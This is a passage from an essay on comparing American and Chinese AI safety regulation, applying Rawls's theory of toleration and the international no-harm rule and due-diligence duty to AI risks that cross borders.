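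China has an advantage over the United States in enforcement. Its security assessments and filing rules give officials a standing system for stopping a public AI service, whereas American officials had to improvise with export law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* shows that Chinese officials are willing to prohibit whole types of product. AI Safety in China also reports that Chinese experts have proposed emergency protocols that would include halting a model's deployment. The Future of Life Institute judged that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba, which both finished above xAI, largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

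This advantage has two limits. The Chinese system developed around controlling content, so regulators who can block a chatbot for its political statements may lack the expertise to judge whether its information about viruses is dangerous. Their power also does not extend to open weights used abroad, which is how many of the best Chinese models reach foreign users.

Chinese institutions have started to address both problems, at least in their published frameworks. The national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found growing concern in it about abuse of open models and loss of human control. Version 3.0 followed a year later. In July 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published the second version of a separate framework for developers. It sets "red lines", outcomes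 developers should treat as unacceptable, for dangers including cyberattacks and biological threats.

A companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia and Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model with open weights. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, for example to approved researchers first. A red model stays unreleased until the developer has re-evaluated it. The framework advises developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it after altering it, which is a sensible standard because released weights can't be recalled. It gives Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Security partners examined the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

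This partly answers the Future of Life Institute's complaint in July that Z.ai had no published framework. But it only advises developers in general, and they face no penalty for ignoring it. The framework also leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Official texts can also lack substance. AI Safety in China found that the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law introduced no new legal requirements.

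American and Chinese documents on AI risks and governance are more alike than the countries' rivalry suggests. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They labelled passages line by line for the risks and governance approaches discussed, then graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong, for example, that users know too little about the AI systems they use.

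The comparison has a few weaknesses. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Donald Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied many of the American passages. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often independent readers would assign the same labels. The most important weakness is that two governments can write the same sentence about reliable AI and enforce it very differently. The study is therefore weak evidence that people in the two countries are equally well protected, though it is good evidence that Americans and Chinese could usefully discuss AI risks.

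### Combining the measures

Suppose a judge scores three invented regimes from 0 to 10 on how well they protect people from AI-assisted hacking. P has a demanding statute, but its developers do little more than the law requires. Q has hardly any law, but its developers are careful. R has little law, and its developers take little care.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on paper | 9 | 3 | 2 |
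| Enforcement | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Practice | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Outcomes | 5 | 7 | 4 |

To get a single score, the judge must decide how much each measure counts. Let *w* be the combined weight of rules and enforcement, split equally between them. Practice and outcomes split the remaining 1 − *w* equally. P averages 8 on rules and enforcement and 4.5 on practice and outcomes, so its score is 8*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*). Q averages 3.5 and 7.5, so its score is 3.5*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*).

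If all four measures count equally, *w* is 0.5 and P leads 6.25 to 5.5. If *w* falls to 0.3, Q leads 6.3 to 5.55. The two tie at 0.4. Two officials who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about which regime is weaker if they choose different values of *w*.

Both officials may be reasonable. Practice is closer to the harm, which favours giving law less weight (a low *w*). But laws are harder to drop than voluntary practices, which can disappear when competition gets tougher, as the abandoned pledges to pause suggest. An official planning for the next ten years might sensibly give law more weight than one concerned with the next ten months.

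R, by contrast, scores below both P and Q however the judge weights the four measures. Q beats R by 1, 1, 5 and 3 points, and P beats it by 7, 4, 1 and 1. A weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it, so P and Q each lead R by at least one point overall. A government that objects to R therefore doesn't need to defend a particular set of weights.

The evidence doesn't support the broad claim that China's regime is weaker than America's, because China is not behind on every measure. In tests, Chinese developers have protected against misuse less well than the leading American ones, but China requires assessments before many public launches and American federal law does not. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that leading Chinese models have shipped with weaker safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, and Chinese developers could see from it what they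 would have to fix.

### Who may judge

Most of the organisations producing the evidence have something to gain from it. CAISI's listed tasks include representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Anthropic sells models that compete with the ones it criticises. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, which might make its graders' standards severe for everyone. Its panel included Yi Zeng, though, who heads a Beijing safety institute. Chinese evaluators also have conflicts of interest. The academy that hid most of the names in its results answers to the ministry responsible for the industry, and Concordia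 wrote its open-weight framework with a developer.

A judge's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its finding, but not to discard it. One check is whether judges also report results that don't suit them. CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with resisting every public hijacking attack, and Concordia gave its best safeguard scores to two American companies. Another check is whether someone with different interests gets a similar result. Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to defeat, though they tested a later model. The finding about weak misuse safeguards does well on both checks, while Anthropic's count of 3 labs in 13 has less support of this kind.

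An independent evaluation would need judges whom no single government appoints. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio (2026), is a partial model because its advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, which probably makes it easier for rival countries to take part. But the report summarises research on AI risks and does not grade countries. A body that graded them would face far more political pressure.

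The judges would also have to test models under comparable conditions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the American models with the filters their public users get, and the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no filters added. This was defensible, because people who host the Chinese models themselves would use them that way. A fair comparison of regimes would test each product as its developer sells it, and separately test what users can do with any public weights. It would use more than one language, because a model can behave differently in Chinese and English. The judges should publish their methods and name the models, withholding only details that would help an attacker.

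Testing finished models would still miss what happens inside companies. The researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring could not have found its gaps from public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. To compare countries, auditors would need the same access at DeepSeek and Moonshot as at OpenAI and Anthropic. No government is likely to give a rival's agency that access, which is a practical argument for an international body to conduct the audits.

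Such an arrangement has drawn some interest in China. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new standards group, has suggested exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept tests done in the other. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai also volunteered support for an international evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

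Graylin thinks that shared test suites and a common vocabulary for incidents could work without shared laws or much trust. As a precedent, Graylin cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. The Chinese participants were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. American sceptics worry that joint standards would make Chinese censorship seem more respectable. A common test limited to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons would avoid most of the censorship problem, since neither government would have to approve the other's rules on speech.

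## Rawls on tolerating societies that are not liberal

Two governments could test AI models together without either approving of how the other governs. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that liberal societies sometimes owe others more than such cooperation. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that they should treat certain nonliberal societies as equals, even though those societies deny their members rights that liberals consider basic. He was writing about war, human rights and poverty, not AI. A liberal government looking for a principled reason to leave foreign AI rules alone could easily turn to his argument, but it is not obvious that the argument covers safety rules.

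### From liberal peoples to decent ones

Rawls writes about "peoples" rather than states. States, as he uses the word, pursue power, territory or wealth without limiting themselves to what is fair to others. A people has interests too, such as its safety and independence, but it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them even when it could gain by cheating.

To work out fair terms, Rawls adapts a thought experiment he first used for a single society. In the original version, people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their wealth, talents and religion, so nobody can tilt the principles in their own favour. In the international version, each liberal people has a representative who knows that they speak for a liberal democracy, but not how large, rich or powerful it is. A representative whose country might be small has good reason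 to oppose a rule that lets large countries do as they please.

Rawls thinks the representatives would accept eight principles. In short, peoples:

1. are free and independent, and respect one another's independence;
2. keep their treaties;
3. are equal parties to the agreements that bind them;
4. do not intervene in one another's affairs;
5. may go to war in self-defence, but for no other reason of their own;
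6. honour human rights;
7. obey limits on how they fight;
8. help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

Most of the principles on Rawls's list come from existing international law. He admits that the list is incomplete and that grave violations of human rights can override the duty not to intervene. The representatives argue only about how to interpret his list and don't compare it with rival lists. Rawls does say they would reject a rule of maximising total human welfare, since no people would agree to suffer losses just because another people gained more.

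So far, only liberal peoples have taken part. Rawls next describes a "decent" people, which is not liberal but passes several tests:

- Peacefulness: it has no aggressive aims, pursues its goals through diplomacy and trade, and respects the political order of other societies.
- Human rights: it secures life, including subsistence and security; freedom from slavery and forced labour; some freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and the like treatment of like cases.
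- Genuine law: its members can see their legal duties as part of a shared idea of justice, and not as mere commands backed by force.
- Good faith: its judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good, and they will defend it in public.

A decent people must also consult its members, though not necessarily by giving everyone an equal vote. In the version Rawls describes most fully, everyone belongs to a group, a body represents each group, and officials must respond to the merits of dissenters' objections. His example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but members of other faiths worship without fear and can hold senior military commands. Dissent there has led to reforms in women's rights.

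Rawls then puts representatives of decent peoples behind their own veil of ignorance. They care about security, independence, trade and the human rights of their members, and they don't want to conquer anyone. He concludes that they would choose the same eight principles. Rawls argues that societies should be treated as equals even when some of them don't treat their own members equally. He compares this to a government consulting the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy.

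Rawls first has liberal peoples settle the terms they would want among themselves, and then asks whether decent peoples could agree to them. The order matters to him because, if the argument works, liberals have not weakened the terms to win everyone's agreement.

### What toleration requires

Rawls argues that toleration requires liberal peoples not to use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent people change its ways, and to recognise it as an equal member in good standing of international society. This is closer to what Forst calls the respect conception than to a truce between rivals, because Rawls wants the arrangement to last even if the balance of power shifts.

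Rawls gives several reasons for tolerating decent societies that are not liberal. If liberal peoples withhold respect, they may cause bitterness and set back reform. Decent societies can change in their own way, as his imagined Kazanistan did, and if liberal institutions really are better, a people that feels respected is more likely to accept them. Self-government is also a good for a people. Rawls adds that decent institutions have features that deserve respect, even though liberals will find the institutions as a whole inadequate, and he denies that the case for toleration rests only on the danger of misjudging foreigners.

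It is less clear how far a liberal government may criticise a decent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* concludes that it should not criticise decent peoples for failing to be liberal. Kok-Chor Tan's *International Toleration* (2005) similarly reads Rawls as limiting judgement first and force second, so a liberal people that tolerates a decent one accepts its government as legitimate. Tan allows that private citizens may still speak out. But Rawls writes that raising critical objections is "the right of liberal peoples", which seems to include more than private citizens. His remarks fit together most naturally if a liberal people may say it thinks equal citizenship is better, but may not treat the lack of it as a reason to deny a decent people its standing. Rawls also opposes government subsidies that reward decent peoples for liberalising, though private groups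 may raise money to encourage it.

Liberal and decent peoples do not tolerate outlaw states. A state is an outlaw if it makes war to advance its own interests or if it violates human rights, even when it threatens nobody abroad. Rawls imagines a developed society, like that of the Aztecs, that is harmless to its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them. Other peoples may publicly expose such practices, refuse economic help and exclude the state from useful cooperation. In grave cases they may impose sanctions or, if those fail, use force. Rawls says philosophy has little to add to the choice among these responses, which is a matter of political judgement about the likely results.

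Rawls describes two remaining kinds of society. "Burdened" societies lack the resources or political traditions to govern themselves well, and he thinks richer peoples should help them. "Benevolent absolutisms" honour human rights but give their members no meaningful say in politics. They have the right to defend themselves, but Rawls does not count them as decent.

### Tan's objection

Critics have attacked Rawls from opposite directions. Audard describes how relativists such as John Gray find his theory dangerously universalistic, since it extends a liberal idea of justice to cultures that may not share it. Yusheng Tan (2024), in *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*, objects that his categories place decent, outlaw and burdened societies in an inferior position. Cosmopolitans, who hold that justice is ultimately owed to individuals wherever they live, complain instead that Rawls accepts too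 much. Kok-Chor Tan's version of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At home, a liberal state tolerates religions and moral outlooks that are not liberal. A church may teach that women should obey their husbands.
2. It does not tolerate political arrangements that deny people their basic liberties. The church may not take away women's right to vote.
3. Decent peoples deny some of those liberties through their political arrangements, as Kazanistan does when it keeps non-Muslims out of high office.
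4. A theory that claims to extend liberal justice to the whole world should keep the same limit, unless it gives a good reason for moving it.
5. Rawls has given no such reason, so liberal peoples should not recognise decent peoples as members in good standing.

Rawls compares tolerating a decent people with tolerating a nonliberal religion at home. Tan replies that a religion at home operates under a liberal constitution, while a decent people has something else in place of that constitution. In an earlier article, *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998), Tan went further and faulted the idea of toleration in Rawls's domestic theory as well as the way he applied it abroad.

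Leaving a country is also much harder than leaving a church, so emigration is a poor safeguard for people who object to living under a decent government. A woman who leaves her church keeps her citizenship, her language and usually her home, all of which she may lose if she leaves Kazanistan. Rawls requires decent peoples to let members emigrate, but he doesn't require any other country to take them in. Someone who lacks only equal political rights would not normally qualify as a refugee.

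Tan also finds the right to dissent inadequate. In some decent societies, women might be able to challenge their subordinate position only through male heads of household or religious leaders, who are part of the hierarchy the women are challenging.

Thomas Pogge, another cosmopolitan, raises a related objection about the first meeting behind the veil, where everyone represents a liberal people. He asks why the representatives would settle for so short a list of human rights when they all believe in free speech and democracy. Rawls answers that, before working out fair terms, they can't know that nonliberal societies are proper targets for sanctions. Tan finds this circular because the exercise was meant to determine whom liberals should tolerate, so the representatives can't trim their principles in advance to avoid offending decent peoples.

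Samuel Freeman, who defends Rawls, offers a less circular explanation, which is that the representatives care only about justice in their own societies. They fear outlaw states because even a government that abuses only its own people may threaten peace, but they have no similar reason to insist that every society be liberal. Tan replies that if the representatives behind the veil spoke for individuals, and did not know which country those individuals would live in, they would want liberal rights everywhere. That is probably true, but it returns to the original disagreement between Rawls and the cosmopolitans over whether the representatives should speak for peoples or individuals.

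### Refusing recognition without intervening

A strict test for recognition can seem to permit too much coercion. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, reports David Reidy's argument that if only liberal democracies had a right to be left alone, England and the United States would have lacked it at the end of the nineteenth century. On that view, other states could rightly have coerced them, perhaps even by force, to give women the vote.

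Tan avoids this result by separating the judgement that a government is unjust from the decision to act on it. Justifying an invasion requires much more than that judgement, including proper authority, a reasonable chance of success, harm in proportion to the good it does, and the failure of peaceful means. Few wars to promote voting rights would meet these conditions. So England in 1890 could have lacked full standing in Tan's sense without anyone being entitled to attack it. A person can also reject Rawls's case for recognition and still oppose interference, as Michael Blake does in a more modest case.

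Rawls and Tan therefore disagree more about milder measures than about war. Tan would let liberal governments encourage reform through official criticism, negotiation, trade incentives and, in suitable conditions, trade penalties. They could also make membership of a trading bloc conditional on reform, as the European Union does. Rawls rules out economic and diplomatic sanctions against decent peoples, so a trade penalty that Tan considers peaceful would break Rawls's rule of toleration. Tan would keep bodies such as the United Nations open to every state, because states have to talk even to illegitimate governments. He would also expect liberal countries to accept criticism in return, for example of the American death penalty.

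Rawls and Tan also have different long-term aims. Rawls thinks a fully just world could still contain decent peoples. Tan thinks a fully just world would consist of liberal societies, and that accommodating decent peoples is a concession to present circumstances.

### Replies on Rawls's behalf

Maffettone's *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls against two other criticisms from the same camp. One is that he contradicts himself. In his domestic theory, Rawls says that a government can keep a whole society loyal to one religion or philosophy only by oppression. Decent societies are often organised around such a doctrine, so it seems he should call them oppressive.

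Maffettone answers that a state can use its power to curtail difference without oppressing people. Almost every law curtails difference, including laws that make all parents send their children to school, which few people would call oppressive. Deciding which uses of power are oppressive requires a standard for how a state should use its power. Rawls uses liberal rights as the standard for liberal societies. Critics who apply it to Kazanistan are assuming that every society should be liberal, which is what they set out to prove. Maffettone adds that people may disagree less deeply in a society without liberal freedoms, because those freedoms help produce such varied beliefs.

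This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, but it is weaker against Tan, who defends the liberal standard rather than just assuming it. Tan appeals to each person's interest in being free to choose and revise a way of life. A Kazanistani who wants to run for president and can't would still have reason to object, even if the standard is controversial.

Maffettone's other reply is that liberal peoples might choose a short list of international rights even if no decent peoples existed. Their own constitutions already protect free speech and democracy, so they would gain little by writing the same rights into international principles, and they would lose some control over their own affairs. Suppose all liberal peoples made a particular egalitarian economic policy an international duty. If one of them later voted for a different policy that was still liberal, it could not make the change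 alone. Even with basic liberties, a country facing repeated terrorist attacks might want to decide for itself how far to restrict speech that supports the attackers.

The reply gives self-determination a role unrelated to flattering nonliberal governments, but it relies on Rawls's assumption that liberal peoples reliably respect their own constitutions. Where they don't, an international guarantee would add protection. Maffettone accepts a trade-off between self-determination and individual rights, and asks only that critics argue for their side of it.

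Neither reply deals with Tan's central complaint, that a nonliberal state is not like a nonliberal religion. To answer it, Maffettone relies on Porter's *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* (2012). Porter reads Rawls as starting from a principle about justification, not from a view about which societies deserve toleration. The principle is that if a person or a people complies with the liberal principles that apply to them, liberals owe them a justification, which should be one they can accept. A devout citizen who obeys a liberal constitution but rejects liberal philosophy is entitled to reasons that don't depend on that philosophy. A decent people is in a similar position, because it follows the principles that apply between peoples but can't accept an argument that begins with free and equal individuals.

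Porter's reading makes the argument look much less circular, since decency now describes a party that keeps the rules without sharing the liberal reasons for them. Tan could still ask why the justification should be addressed to the people as a whole when some of its members reject their government's terms. The reading strongly supports dealing with decent governments as equals when negotiating international rules, but it gives liberals less reason to think well of how those governments treat dissenters.

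Shang accepts Rawls's general approach but finds a gap in his tests of decency. Rawls respects decent societies in large part because they listen to dissent. Yet the rights he treats as human rights proper correspond to Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which excludes Article 19, on free expression, and Article 20, on peaceful assembly. A government could respect every right on the list and still silence its critics. Shang would revise the list so that such a government no longer counts as decent, which seems sensible whatever one thinks of Tan's objection.

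### Three states with weak AI rules

Philosophers have already applied Rawls to AI. In 2020 Iason Gabriel drew on Rawls to ask which values AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. Gabriel's suggestions included looking for principles, such as human rights, that people with different beliefs can each support for their own reasons, and asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe from accidents and misuse and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. Gabriel also doubted that each society could simply align AI with its own idea of justice, partly because a global technology may be hard to divide up by country. *Artificial Persons* (2026) used Rawls's account of what makes someone a person to ask whether an AI system could be one. Neither work deals with how one country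 should treat another's AI laws.

Rawls's own theory is awkward to use for that purpose because it sorts whole societies by their political order rather than single policies by how dangerous they are. A liberal democracy can have weaker AI rules than an authoritarian state.

Suppose a liberal state, a decent state and an outlaw state all let developers publish a model's weights without first testing whether the model can help people break into hospital networks.

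Other liberal peoples must tolerate the liberal state. They can criticise its rule and propose a treaty, but they may not impose sanctions to make it legislate. They could probably keep its untested models out of their own hospitals, since Rawls bans sanctions meant to change a people's ways, and this measure would be meant to protect patients.

The decent state should get the same treatment. If a liberal government tolerated the rule in an ally but punished a decent state for it, safety could not explain the difference. Tan would permit some pressure on the decent state, but only because it denies political liberties, and that reason would remain even if its AI rules were the best in the world. Porter's principle is useful here as advice about persuasion. A liberal government asking a decent one for better tests should base its case on attacks on hospitals, which both have reason to fear,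 rather than on liberal ideas about the individual.

The decent state's AI policy could indirectly affect whether it counts as decent. If the government jailed engineers for warning that a model was dangerous, instead of answering them, that would be evidence that it does not take dissent seriously and so is not decent. But because of the gap Shang identifies, Rawls's list of rights protects such engineers less than one might expect.

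The outlaw state has lost its claim to toleration, and other peoples may refuse to sell it AI chips whether its testing rules are good or bad. Adopting a strict testing law would not make it decent. Weak testing rules might still affect which measures are wise. If cutting off all contact meant that the state's engineers never heard about a serious flaw in their models, everyone could end up less safe.

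Anyone applying Rawls's categories to the rivalry between the United States and China would first have to decide which one China belongs in. That depends on how China treats dissenters and minorities and how it behaves abroad. Testing a Chinese model's safeguards cannot settle it. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about Chinese AI and reach opposite conclusions about toleration because they disagree about Chinese politics. Tan suggests that the constitutions of Singapore, Jordan, Malaysia and a few other countries come close to Rawls's idea of decency, but warns that the categories are ideal types that no real country fits exactly.

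Rawls's eighth principle requires peoples to help burdened societies, meaning those whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government at all. A poor country with no AI testers is not necessarily burdened in this sense, because a country can be well governed without an AI testing laboratory. Helping a well-governed country build one may be a good idea, but the principle does not require it.

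Rawls's demand that peoples coexist peacefully is the part of his view closest to AI safety. A state that used AI to attack its neighbours' power grids as part of a campaign of expansion would be an aggressor, and its use of software would make little difference. But a state that carelessly lets developers publish dangerous models has no aggressive aims. One could argue instead that such carelessness violates human rights, since Rawls's right to life includes security. The violations he has in mind, however, are on the scale of slavery and mass murder, and a lax testing rule is a different sort of wrong unless the government knows it is exposing people to mass death.

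Rawls's remarks about territory are more promising. He holds that a people must look after its land and regulate its population size, and may not make up for failing to do so by conquering other peoples or moving onto their land without consent. This principle could easily be extended to say that a people may not impose the harms of its careless AI rules on others. Representatives behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether their country builds frontier models or only suffers when criminals misuse them, so they would have reason to accept some duty of care. They would also worry that too strict a duty would deprive them of useful medicines and other benefits, and the veil alone does not determine how strict the duty should be.

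Rawls says that other principles need to be added to his eight, so a duty of care would be consistent with his theory. The duty would bind liberal, decent and outlaw states alike, because a hospital that loses its computers suffers the same harm whether or not the AI model involved came from a democracy.

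## Risks that cross borders as a limit on toleration

Most reasons for leaving a foreign society alone assume that its choices affect mainly its own members. AI rules often don't fit this assumption, because criminals can use a model released in one country to attack hospitals in another. A government that objects on these grounds doesn't have to decide whether the other society is liberal or decent. Its argument goes:

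1. Toleration covers what a society does to itself.
2. Weak AI rules in one country can endanger people in others.
3. To that extent, the weak rules fall outside toleration.

John Stuart Mill argued that others may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to someone else. Limiting toleration when risks cross borders applies much the same idea to states.

### Harm, risk and failure to regulate

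The first premise is too strong. People can tolerate things that hurt them, such as a neighbour's loud parties, and a government might tolerate a foreign rule that endangers its citizens to avoid a dispute that could lead to war. But when a danger crosses the border, fewer reasons for toleration are available. State A's main reason for deferring to state B's laws is that B's people are entitled to govern themselves, and this doesn't entitle them to decide which risks A's people will run. Other reasons, such as keeping the peace, may still apply. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that self-government gives A no reason to tolerate the part of B's regime that endangers outsiders.

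The second premise is well supported for some dangers. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A cyberattack or an infection can reach people far from the country that allowed the model's release.

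A state can harm foreigners or merely put them at risk. If state B's intelligence service uses an AI system to shut down hospitals in state A, B has done harm, and hardly any theory of toleration would protect it. If B's government publishes a dangerous model that nobody has misused yet, it has only imposed a risk. A's people can still complain, just as villagers can complain about a driver who speeds past their school and hits nobody. But everyone imposes some risk on others, so A's people have to show that this risk is unreasonably large.

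In the usual AI case, a private company in state B releases the model, and B's government fails to stop it. State A's complaint then depends on B having a duty to regulate. One argument for this duty starts from B's sovereignty. B claims that nobody else may send inspectors to the company or order it to stop. If only B has the authority to control the danger, outsiders can reasonably expect B to use it.

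### The no-harm rule

International lawyers have dealt with this kind of failure for over a century, mostly in disputes about ships, factories and rivers. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, traces the rule on cross-border environmental harm to a dispute over a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in the American state of Washington. A company ran the smelter, but the United States brought its claim against Canada. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited the rule to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing" evidence.

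Eight years later the Court stated a broader rule in the *Corfu Channel* case, which Britain brought after mines in Albanian waters damaged its warships. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Because the rule is not limited to pollution, lawyers often cite it when discussing computer attacks.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in more detail in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under the articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. States that might be harmed have a right to take part in managing the risk but can't veto the activity. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to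 a UN account of their history.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the two countries share. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental damage to another state, and must assess projects that might cause it. The Court found that Uruguay had broken procedural duties, but without proof of damage it did not find a breach of the duty to prevent harm. Some lawyers concluded that a careless state does not breach that duty until damage occurs.

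The Court rejected that reading in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a state can now break the duty by failing to take adequate precautions, whether or not harm follows. The Court also rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. The duty also applies where many states and companies each add to a common danger, even if nobody can work out each one's share. Because each state owes this duty to all others, any state may object to a breach, even one that has suffered no damage.

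### What due diligence requires

The no-harm rule requires due diligence, which means making the efforts one could reasonably expect of a state in the circumstances. A state that took proper precautions has not broken the rule if an accident still happens.

Governments can't decide for themselves how much care they owe other countries. Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which raided Union shipping for the Confederacy. Britain later argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that a neutral state must amend its laws if they are insufficient. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for not having regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The International Law Commission cites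 both cases.

According to the climate opinion, due diligence involves:

- passing suitable rules for public and private operators, and monitoring and enforcing them;
- seeking out scientific information about the danger, and assessing risky projects in advance;
- using readily available technology that reduces the danger;
- taking account of international standards, including non-binding ones;
- notifying and consulting other states where this is needed to prevent harm.

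The more probable and serious the harm, the more the Court expects a state to do to prevent it. It also expects more of rich, well-organised states, and more of any state as its capacity grows. A country that lacks the means to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm, but it must still use the means it has. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, lists very similar factors in a resolution on protecting areas outside any state's territory, such as the high seas.

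If the same standard applied to AI, it would demand the most from the United States and China, which have the leading developers and plenty of experts. Neither would clearly meet it. The American companies' September accord is only a moral commitment, while the Court expects enforcement. China's rules for generative AI don't cover the use of Chinese open-weight models abroad. Like the care Britain took in the *Alabama* affair, they protect people at home better than the foreigners who face the danger.

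### Applying the rule to AI

It is uncertain whether the law already goes this far. The climate opinion concerns the environment. The International Law Commission's articles also protect people and property, but only from the "physical consequences" of an activity. In the Commission's example of stored weapons, the articles cover an accidental explosion, which results from the nature of the explosives, but not the weapons' use in war, because storage doesn't in itself lead to that. An earlier draft also said that the harm must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final text omits those words but keeps the example, so the omission probably changes little.

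The *Corfu Channel* rule looks easier to extend, but *A General Obligation of Due Diligence* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that it creates a single duty that automatically covers every kind of activity. The moral argument is stronger than the legal one. A patient who dies because an attacker switched off a ventilator is harmed at least as much as a farmer who loses a crop to fumes, and whether code or fumes crossed the border makes no moral difference.

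Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage, and argue that it now extends beyond environmental law. They also rely on the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats that no human controls. In one case, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. Since a state can also be responsible for damage its activities cause abroad, Druzin and colleagues conclude that it must license and supervise dangerous AI development.

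Their claim about precaution is the weakest part of their case. They acknowledge that, according to a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. A few months after their article, the climate opinion made precaution part of due diligence, but only for environmental harm. Their argument from the right to life is stronger because courts have already applied that right to natural disasters, industrial hazards and hospitals. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) examines how the prevention duty might limit another untried technology, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and shows that the duty's implications depend on which of several competing interpretations one accepts.

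Druzin and colleagues find that human rights law places no binding duty directly on private developers. Under UN principles, companies should respect human rights, but they can ignore those principles without breaking international law. The state therefore has to control the developers. Developers still can't excuse themselves by saying nobody can predict what their systems will do. If they know this and go ahead despite a grave risk, Druzin and colleagues think they should bear more responsibility.

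Attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an act, is harder. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings about a cyberattack by a state's AI system, none of which proves the others: which state's system carried it out, who deployed the system, and who commanded the deployment. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) adds that opaque systems make it difficult to trace an attack to anyone's intentions. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link some AI systems to any jurisdiction.

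The prevention duty avoids part of this problem. A has to show only that B failed to take reasonable precautions with a developer under its control, not that B ordered an attack or that one took place, and a published model usually has a known developer and release date. If the company is based in one country and its data centre is in another, the Commission's articles require both countries to comply. Compensation for an attack would still require proof of what caused it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that legal scholars and institutions have done too little work on liability and compensation for cross-border AI harm. Maroz, in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior*, holds that existing international law applies to AI but may not cover all its risks, and argues for a UN treaty.

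### Three cases

Suppose companies in B, and nowhere else, use an AI hiring tool that unfairly rejects women. The no-harm rule doesn't apply, because the Commission excludes harm that stays inside the country responsible. A may call the tool unjust and ban it from its own market, but cross-border risk gives A no reason to threaten B. If B used such tools to shut women out of work altogether, A might have a case based on human rights, which would not depend on any danger to A's own people. Bengio and colleagues also leave bias out of their 2026 report, though they covered it in 2025. They did so to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission isn't a judgment of how much bias matters.

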